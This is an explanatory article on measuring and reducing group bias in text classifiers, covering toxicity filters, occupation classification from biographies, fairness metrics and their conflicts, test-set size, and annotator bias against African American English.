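# Reducing group bias in text classifiers: the methods and the evidence for them

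## What group bias in a text classifier is and where it comes from

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document one label from a fixed set. Websites use them to find toxic comments, and recruitment services can use them to sort CVs by occupation. A classifier has group bias when it makes more errors, or worse ones, on texts by or about one social group than on those by or about another. For example, a toxicity filter may remove harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about Christians, and a CV sorter may recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Gender, race and religion are protected attributes, which are social characteristics that errors should not depend on. The group gap is the difference between groups in an error rate or other performance figure, measured on real texts.

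### Building a text classifier

Developers usually begin with labelled examples, which are texts paired with the right answer. The program then turns each text into numbers. The simplest way, the bag of words, records which words of the vocabulary occur in the text and ignores their order. A logistic regression gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum into a probability.

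Later methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or whole texts. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. An encoder such as BERT is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, taking each word's context into account. Its makers pretrain it on a large body of general text. To build a classifier, a developer then adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three encoders of the BERT family on sets of 25,000 to 560,000 texts, and one pass through the data was typically enough.

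A prompted classifier is a large language model that needs no training on the task. It receives an instruction, the permitted labels and the text, sometimes with a few solved examples, and answers with a label. Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuned encoders with two such models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The comparison used macro F1, a measure that gives every label equal importance. The best prompted model scored 96.5 on film reviews, against 94.8 for the best encoder, but the best encoder led by 94.6 to 91.4 on sorting news by topic. Classifying a million news texts cost $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted model, so a site that checks comments in bulk still has a reason to fine-tune an encoder.

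Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The operator chooses a threshold, and every text that scores above it gets the label.

### Three ways a group enters a text

A member of a group may have written a text, or the text may describe a member or mention the group. All three can be true of the same text, but each case calls for different data and different remedies.

A text can be connected to a group through its author, the person it describes or the group it discusses. The connection through the author is the hardest to see. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two nearly identical messages about visiting a friend's new home. A neural network labelled the one by a white American as positive and the other, which contained "yup" and "goin", as negative, although those words have no bearing on the sentiment. In biographies and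 CVs, the person's protected attribute shows in names, pronouns and details of their life. Comments about a group usually name it with an identity term, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman".

For gender, *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the person spoken about, the person speaking and the person spoken to, since each affects the wording differently. This matters in practice because a developer can use a word list to find and replace identity terms, but a message whose author's race shows only in its style may contain no such terms.

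### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the classifier's labels with the true ones. Suppose a toxicity filter reads 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic:

| | Flagged as toxic | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not toxic (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

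Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 comments mention a particular group. Of these, 72 are harmless, and the filter flags 18 of the 72. The FPR for this group is 25%, against about 3% for all other comments. The filter still labels 93.5% of all comments correctly, so its operator could not detect the gap from overall accuracy alone.

A false positive in a toxicity filter silences someone who did nothing wrong, and a false negative leaves abuse in place. For a classifier that sorts people by occupation, the true positive rate (TPR) matters most, because a low TPR means the classifier misses many of the people who do the job.

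### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Any word that helps predict the label gains weight, whatever the reason. Researchers informally call a correlation spurious when a feature is useful in the training data but unreliable in general (*Informativeness and Invariance*, 2022). *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the stricter view that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse it. Even "amazing" does not settle whether a review is favourable, because the sentence may be sarcastic or contain a "not".

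Civil Comments, the standard dataset for texts that mention groups, shows how strong such links can be. Its comments come from independent English-language news sites and date from 2015 to 2017 (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). The platform that hosted them closed in 2017 and released them for research, and about ten people rated each comment (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published 1.8 million of the comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of these, raters also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or disabilities the comment referred to. Raters could catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms might miss.

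In this dataset, 8% of comments are toxic. The share is 14% among comments that mention women, 15% for men, 21% for transgender people and 28% for homosexual people. The odds of toxicity are about 0.09 to 1 overall and 0.40 to 1 for comments that mention homosexual people, so a logistic regression with no other information would multiply the odds by roughly 4.6 for such a mention. If the rest of a harmless comment gave it a 20% probability of being toxic, the mention would raise that to 53%, and a classifier with a 50% threshold would label the comment toxic.

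A real classifier also learns from the insults in toxic comments, which should reduce the weight it gives to words that name groups, but not eliminate it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced high toxicity scores for "I am a gay man" to Wikipedia comments in which "gay" appeared mostly in abuse. The problem persists with pretrained encoders. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The model mislabelled 5.35% of the test comments. Its error rate was 20 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned white people than for comments that mentioned no group. The gap was 17 points for comments that mentioned black people and also 17 points for those that mentioned gay and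 lesbian people. Each of these groups had only 129 to 276 test comments, so the margin of error is roughly five to seven points, which is too small to explain the gaps.

Liu and colleagues created the skew on purpose, so their experiment is better evidence of cause. Their training sets had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, and equal numbers from two groups of authors. But positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by four to one in one group, and the ratio was reversed in the other. In the test that classified tweets as happy or sad, white authors were the group with mostly happy examples. The network then labelled 47% of white authors' sad tweets as happy, against 23% of black authors', and it missed 21% of white authors' happy tweets, against 63% of black authors'. When the researchers evened out the ratio, the difference in how often the two groups received the positive label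 became small.

Borkan and colleagues list several sources of such skews: the make-up of a site's users, the prejudices of labellers, and the way developers select texts for labelling. Some groups do attract more abuse than others, so even a representative sample with accurate labels can lead a classifier to treat mentions of those groups as signs of abuse. Labels can also be wrong mainly for one group, as when raters mistake its dialect for rudeness.

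Prompted classifiers have no training set for the task, yet they too treat groups differently. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, prompted the language model Qwen2.5-7B to label texts from Civil Comments. The model flagged comments that mention Muslims 23 percentage points more often than comments that mention Christians. Part of this gap in flagging rates may reflect a real difference in how many of the comments are toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that false alarms in language models may come from an uneven mix of topics in the pretraining text and from safety training that penalises certain themes too heavily.

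### Women, men and 28 occupations

The same mechanism also works in text without abuse, and De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied it in professional biographies. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The classifier had to predict the occupation named in the opening sentence from the rest of the biography. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, so the data cover only women and men. The collection, now usually called BiasBios, became the standard dataset for studying group bias in texts that describe a member of a group.

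The team trained three classifiers: a bag of words, an average of word embeddings, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. For each occupation they subtracted the men's TPR from the women's:

gap = P(predicted *y* | woman, true occupation *y*) − P(predicted *y* | man, true occupation *y*)

The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

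Surgeons fit a general pattern. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more the true positive rate (TPR) favoured women over men. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. If few surgeons are women, then "she" is evidence against "surgeon", and a classifier trained only to maximise accuracy will use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this by removing first names and swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she", which left the information about the person's work unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network.

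The pattern also appears in newer language models. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) inserted 470 first names into the same biographies and prompted four small language models to name the occupation. For occupations with a gender skew, the true positive rate was higher when the name matched the stereotype. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, recognised pastors more often when they had men's names and dietitians more often when they had women's names.

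### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

Hiding the protected attribute from a classifier can narrow the gaps between groups without closing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then retrained all three classifiers. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74 for the three classifiers.

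Removing names and pronouns from a biography still leaves proxies, which are other words that carry information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. To measure how much information about gender remained, the researchers trained new classifiers to guess gender from biographies without names and pronouns, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5% and the neural network 68.2%. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". When names and pronouns were absent, the occupation classifier gave more weight to "women" in every occupation.

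Deleting more words would not solve this, because much of the vocabulary is weakly associated with gender, and many of those words also give information about the job. Dinan and colleagues compared how often words occur in Wikipedia biographies of each gender with how often they occur overall. "Presiding" and "oversee" were among the most over-represented words for men, and "danced" and "happily" were among those for women. Deleting "women" from the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health would also remove a clue to the occupation.

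A classifier can respond to pronouns even if they were removed from its training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one neural network on biographies with pronouns and another on biographies without them. When they tested the second network on biographies with pronouns, it put more weight on "she" than the first did. They attribute this to the embeddings, which give a model information about words absent from its own training texts. A developer who removes pronouns from the training data must therefore also remove them from the texts the model will classify.

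Part of the remaining gap may arise because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different things or present themselves differently, but the study could not separate these explanations. It also found that the network gave some weight to the word "women" in occupations with little or no gap. A classifier can use gender information without producing unequal error rates, so removing the information and closing the gap are separate aims.

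### Where developers can intervene

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, sort methods for reducing bias by the stage at which they act. Before training, developers can change the data, for instance by adding harmless comments that mention a group. During training, they can change the objective so that it penalizes gaps between groups. After training, they can keep the model and change how they use its scores, for example by setting a different threshold. Of the 341 publications in the survey, 123 worked before training, 212 during it and 56 after it, with some combining stages. The survey covers methods for tabular data and leaves out those that apply only to text, so its counts are a rough guide for text classifiers.

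With text, the choice of method depends largely on who controls the model. A developer who fine-tunes an encoder controls the labelled examples but inherits the associations the encoder learned in pretraining, and so may also have to alter the embeddings. A company that rents a language model usually controls only the prompt and how it uses the output.

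## Choosing a measure of bias and building the test set

A developer who wants to narrow a gap between groups must first decide which gap to measure, and on which texts. The same classifier can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Suppose a toxicity filter reads 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 160 | 80 |
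| Non-toxic comments | 800 | 900 |
| Non-toxic comments flagged | 160 | 45 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The filter catches toxic comments about A and B equally well, so the true positive rate (TPR) gap is 0. But it flags 20% of harmless comments about A and only 5% of those about B, so the false positive rate (FPR) gap is 0.15.

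### Demographic parity and equalized odds

In the formulas below, *G* is the group, *Y* the true label and *Ŷ* the classifier's label, with 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. Demographic parity requires that every group receive the label equally often:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

In the example the two sides are 0.32 and 0.125, a gap of 0.195. A perfect classifier would flag 20% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B, so it would still show a gap of 0.10. To close that gap, the site would have to leave up abuse of A or remove harmless comments about B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and add that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

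They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only texts with the same true label:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

For *y* = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for *y* = 0, equal false positive rates. A perfect classifier always satisfies it. The example filter meets the requirement for toxic comments but not for harmless ones.

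Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome. For a CV sorter, this means equal TPRs across groups. For a toxicity filter, the favourable outcome is for a comment to stay online, so equal opportunity means equal FPRs.

### Summarising many groups or classes

A real test may cover 50 identity terms or 28 occupations, and developers usually want a single number to compare models. Dixon and colleagues add up how far each term's error rate lies from the overall rate. Their two measures are the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

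FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPRₜ is the false positive rate on texts that contain the term *t*, and FNR is the false negative rate, or 1 − TPR. In the example, the overall FPR is 205 out of 1,700, about 0.121. Group A's rate is 0.079 higher and group B's is 0.071 lower, so the FPED is 0.15. The FNED is 0 because both groups have the same FNR. Because the FPED is a sum, it grows with the number of terms. A developer can use it to compare two classifiers on the same list of terms, but not to compare results from different lists.

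For classifiers with many classes, the usual summary comes from Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*. They start from the gap between women's and men's TPRs in each occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had measured it, and take the root mean square:

Gap(RMS) = √( (1/|*C*|) Σ Gap(*c*)² )

*C* is the set of occupations, and Gap(*c*) is the TPR gap in occupation *c*. The team chose to square the gaps because this gives large gaps more weight. Squaring also prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. For example, gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.08 but a root mean square of 0.117. Each occupation counts equally, so in BiasBios rappers affect the result as much as professors do, although there are far fewer of them. The measure drops the sign of each gap, so a developer still needs the separate gaps to see which gender the classifier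 disadvantages. Romanov and colleagues also report the largest single gap.

### Measures that need no threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold, but some sites set no threshold and use the raw scores to sort comments for moderators. A common measure for scores is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5.

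Borkan and colleagues divide the test set into comments that mention a group (the subgroup) and all others (the background), then calculate three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments from the subgroup. A low value points to false positives for the group.
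- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments from the subgroup. A low value points to false negatives.

Suppose harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.7. In the subgroup, harmless comments score 0.5 and 0.65, and toxic ones score 0.8 and 0.9. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1, because the toxic subgroup comments score higher than the harmless comments in both groups. The BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the harmless subgroup comment at 0.65 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.6. Any single threshold would therefore either flag that harmless comment or miss that toxic one.

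Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in the first version of Perspective, a toxicity classifier available to websites. On artificial sentences with the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43. The classifier could separate abuse of homosexual people from harmless sentences about them, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with that word as more toxic than a toxic sentence from the background.

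Scores can also shift without changing the order of toxic and non-toxic comments. To detect this, the team compared subgroup and background comments with the same true label. Their average equality gap is one half minus the probability that the background comment scores higher than the subgroup comment. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. For "bisexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.97, which looks fine, but the average equality gap on non-toxic sentences was 0.35. Such a shift may do no harm at one threshold but considerable harm at a lower one.

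These measures replaced an earlier one, pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced. It is the AUC of a sample from the subgroup combined with an equally large sample from the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed why it is unreliable on real data. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: the three above and the AUC of the general sample. The weights depend on how many toxic and harmless comments each part contains. The team deleted half of the harmless test sentences that contained "gay", which cut the weight of the BPSN comparison from 25% to about 17%. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the bias had shrunk, although the classifier was the same. The measure works only if every group has the same proportion of toxic comments, which is rare in real data.

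### Swapping the identity term

All the measures so far compare different texts. The counterfactual gap is the change in a classifier's output when only the identity terms in a text change. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the counterfactual token fairness gap of a text *x* as

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all *x′* in Φ(*x*)

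where *f* is the classifier's score and Φ(*x*) the set of copies in which another identity term replaces the original. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain such a term. Their neural network gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. With "straight" the score was 0.02, with "Christian" 0.04, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Muslim" 0.46. Over these four swaps, the gap for the original sentence is 0.78. On short harmless comments from a real forum the average gap was 0.14.

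A counterfactual gap of zero is not always desirable. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good filter should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer such pairs among harmless comments, so they reported results for harmless and toxic comments separately. The gap also doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that gives every text the same score has a gap of zero.

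### Why the requirements conflict

In the example, 20% of the comments about A are toxic and 10% of those about B. These shares are the groups' base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that the base rate *p* ties the error rates to precision:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

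For group A this gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.111 × 0.5625 × 0.8 = 0.05, as in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same TPR and precision, their FPRs must differ. If the developer raised A's precision to 0.64 to match B's and kept both TPRs at 0.80, A's FPR would be 0.1125, still more than twice B's. If the developer instead lowered A's FPR to 0.05, equalized odds would hold, but 80% of the flags on comments about A would be correct, compared with 64% for B.

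Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity. Once TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the gap in flagging rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. With these base rates, the gap disappears only if the filter flags harmless comments as often as toxic ones, which would make the filter useless.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for three conditions on scores. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the texts scored 0.7 in each group are toxic. The second is that toxic texts have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmless texts also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect.

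Simple algebra shows why. For each group, let *p* be the base rate, *x* the average score of toxic texts and *y* the average score of harmless ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, then *p* must be too. The exception is a classifier that makes no mistakes, for which *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and the fraction *y*/(1 − *x*) is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold together only when the base rates are nearly equal or the classifier is nearly perfect. Base rates in Civil Comments differ widely between groups, so a developer using it has to choose among the conditions.

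### Matching the measure to the use

The choice of bias measure should depend on what happens to a text after the classifier labels it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a filter that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, this disadvantages people who want to discuss the subject. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those comments appear sooner and the others wait longer. If the site publishes all checked comments in one batch, the same scores may harm no one.

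For automatic deletion, the FPR gap measures how unequally the filter deletes harmless comments across groups. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) compared FPRs for a similar reason, arguing that calibration matters mathematically but does not reflect what users experience. A developer should report the TPR gap as well, because a filter could close the FPR gap by letting through abuse aimed at one group. For a CV sorter, the developer should report the TPR gap for each occupation, along with the root mean square and maximum of those gaps. If moderators work through a ranked queue, BPSN and BNSP AUC fit better. If they see only flagged comments, unequal precision means that a flag is less likely to be correct for one group than for another.

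Demographic parity suits cases in which law or policy demands equal selection rates, and Chouldechova gives employment and admissions as examples. A developer can also calculate it without knowing the true labels. But a gap in flagging rates combines the classifier's errors with real differences between the groups.

Error rates also have a weakness, which is that a group's FPR depends on how many easy cases the group contains, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out. If the test set in the example had another 800 comments about A, all obviously harmless, the FPR for A would fall from 20% to 10%, though the filter would still flag the same 160 harmless comments. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* likewise found that sampling gives teams considerable leeway in how they calculate the measure. Developers therefore need to sample texts in the same way for every group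 and keep the test set fixed while they compare methods.

With so many measures available, one of them will often improve by chance. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, guarded against this when they tested a method on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They reported gaps in both selection rates and error rates, and decided beforehand not to count a reduction of less than 0.05 in the selection gap as meaningful.

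### Three kinds of test set

| Test set | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Certain labels, same sentences for every group | Simple language, listed terms only |
| Real texts with swapped terms | Natural wording, isolates the effect of the term | Some swaps make no sense or change the right label |
| Real texts with group annotations | Shows the errors users will meet | Expensive, few examples of small groups |

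To build a template set, a developer writes sentences with a gap, such as "I hate all ___", and inserts each identity term. Dixon and colleagues produced 77,000 examples this way, half of them toxic, from about 50 terms. Every term has the same proportion of toxic sentences, so differences in base rates cannot distort the results. But few people write like the templates, so a classifier may do well on the test set and badly on real comments.

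Borkan and colleagues used both templates and real comments to test Perspective before and after its makers retrained it on extra harmless examples, most of them short. On the templates, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Most groups also improved on real comments of under 100 characters, but the scores changed much less on real comments of all lengths. A developer who had looked only at the templates would have overestimated how well the retraining worked. Templates are still useful as a quick check for large problems, because the groups that fared worst on them also fared worst on real comments.

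Swapping identity terms in real texts keeps the language natural, but some swaps don't make sense. Changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to church" produces an odd sentence because "church" is also associated with Christians. Many identity terms also have a second meaning, so replacing "black" in "black coffee" doesn't test for group bias. Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks), where swaps more often make sense.

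Of the three, only annotated real texts can measure the group gap, because the gap is by definition about errors on real texts. They need reliable labels for toxicity and for the groups mentioned, and the sample may differ from the texts a site receives. For part of their identity annotation, Borkan and colleagues used models to pick out comments likely to mention a group, so that raters would see enough of them.

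### Passing one test and failing another

A classifier can have no counterfactual gap and still have a large group gap. If it ignores all identity terms, swapping them doesn't change its predictions, but those predictions can still depend on proxies for identity. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, set the weights of gendered words in an occupation classifier to zero. This removed the counterfactual gap entirely but left a TPR gap in most occupations.

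The reverse can happen when groups appear in different contexts. Suppose a filter adds 0.3 to the score of any comment that contains "Muslim", and the harmless comments about Muslims in the test set are recipes and event notices that would otherwise score 0.1. They score 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so they cause no false positives and the FPR gap may be zero. But a harmless political comment that scores 0.3 about Christians would score 0.6 about Muslims, and the filter would flag it. A counterfactual test reveals this before such comments arrive. Garg and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that is always right in the contexts where each term occurs and always wrong in those where it does not. Because the two tests measure different things, a developer who has the data should run both.

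### How many examples a subgroup needs

A measured error rate is an estimate, and for small groups it is a rough one. For rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ texts, the 95% margin of error of the gap is approximately

1.96 × √( *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂ )

The following table applies this to the FPRs in the worked example:

| Harmless comments | FPR of A | FPR of B | Gap |
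|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per group | 20% ± 8 | 5% ± 4 | 15 ± 9 points |
| 200 per group | 20% ± 6 | 5% ± 3 | 15 ± 6 points |
| 800 for A, 900 for B | 20% ± 3 | 5% ± 1 | 15 ± 3 points |

With 100 harmless comments per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. A sample of that size is enough to show that a gap exists, but not to tell whether a method has reduced it by a third. The measured TPR gap in the example is zero, but it has a margin of almost 10 points either way because it was calculated from 200 toxic comments in one group and 100 in the other.

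Toxic comments are usually scarcer than non-toxic ones. In Civil Comments, 2,499 comments mention transgender people, and 21% of these are toxic. A test set containing a tenth of the data would have about 53 of these toxic comments, and a TPR of 80% measured on them would have a margin of error of 11 points. Rare classes cause the same difficulty. Only 5 of the 1,000 test judgments that El Kacemi and colleagues used had the label for Article 9, on freedom of religion, even before dividing them by group.

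A developer can also work out the required size in advance. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula:

*N* = ½ × ( (*z*α + *z*β) / (arcsin√*r*₁ − arcsin√*r*₂) )²

*N* is the number of texts per group. The two *z* values depend on the significance level and on the chance of detecting a real gap, and they add up to 2.93 for a one-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of detection. A developer needs about 76 harmless comments per group to distinguish an FPR of 20% from one of 5%, and about 985 to distinguish 20% from 15%.

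Stricter methods require more examples. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that 11,903 examples are necessary to establish a 5-point difference in accuracy with 95% confidence. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns, had 3,160, enough only for differences of about 10 points or more. The calculation assumes the largest possible variance, so 11,903 is a safe upper limit. At error rates of 15% and 20%, the ordinary approximation would require roughly 900 examples in total.

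Noise also inflates any summary over many groups, since random deviations in either direction count as differences. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a classifier with the same true performance of 80% in 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone makes the measured rates in such groups vary with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Similarly, with 50 terms, 100 harmless texts for each and a true FPR of 10% throughout, FPED would be about 1.2 when it should be 0. Lum and colleagues recommend the variance between groups as the summary, because its error is known and the developer can subtract it. The error is the average sampling variance, *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* for a group with rate *r* and size *n*.

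Pass-or-fail rules are especially unreliable in small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) split two standard tabular datasets at random 20 times, trained a model on each split and applied a fixed limit to the gap. For one small group, the model failed in about half of the splits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) required at least 30 positive and 30 negative examples per group, but the confidence interval included the pass mark of 0.05 in 17 of 60 verdicts. Running the same models with different numerical settings reversed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

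A non-significant result in a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a true gap of 0.15 in about 9% of simulation runs when the subgroup had 5 examples and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating undetected gaps in small groups as unresolved and reporting the raw gap with its confidence interval and the number of examples. A developer can then collect more texts or combine related groups. If neither is possible, only indirect evidence remains, such as which words the classifier relies on.

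## Checking the labels and the group information

To compute an error rate for each group, a developer needs the correct label for every test text and the group it belongs to. The labels can be wrong because the people who assign them may misread how one group writes. The group is often unknown, so developers have to do without it or infer it, which can introduce errors.

### How annotators label African American English

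African American English (AAE) is a variety of English used by many African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined how annotators had labelled AAE tweets in two datasets widely used to train classifiers. The Davidson dataset (2017) has 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset (2018) has 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

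Neither dataset records who wrote the tweets, so the team inferred the dialect from the wording. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets with location data. The model links words to the racial make-up of the areas where people use them, and estimates the probability that each tweet is in AAE. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35).

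Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of mostly white areas). Among tweets that annotators had not called abusive, the Founta classifier labelled 26.0% of those in AAE as abusive, against 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

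A correlation alone does not prove that the annotators were wrong, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its inferred dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. In the first group, 42.5% of ratings of AAE tweets marked the tweet as possibly offensive to someone. The share fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Workers also found fewer AAE tweets offensive to themselves when they considered race (18.0%, down from 26.9%), but knowing the dialect had no significant effect on this. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the same tweet can receive a different label depending on what the annotator knows about its author.

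In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar associations in five datasets. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset and ran it on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. The one trained on the Founta dataset labelled 17.8% of the AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 8.0% of the others. Only the "racism" label in one dataset was assigned significantly less often to AAE tweets, and the classifier trained on that dataset almost never used it.

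These tweets had no toxicity labels, so part of the gap could come from real differences in abuse or swearing. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same keyword. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others. Among tweets with a reclaimed form of a racial slur, the Davidson classifier labelled AAE tweets as hate speech less often than the others, but as offensive more often. Most gaps shrank in these comparisons but did not disappear, so keywords explain only part of them.

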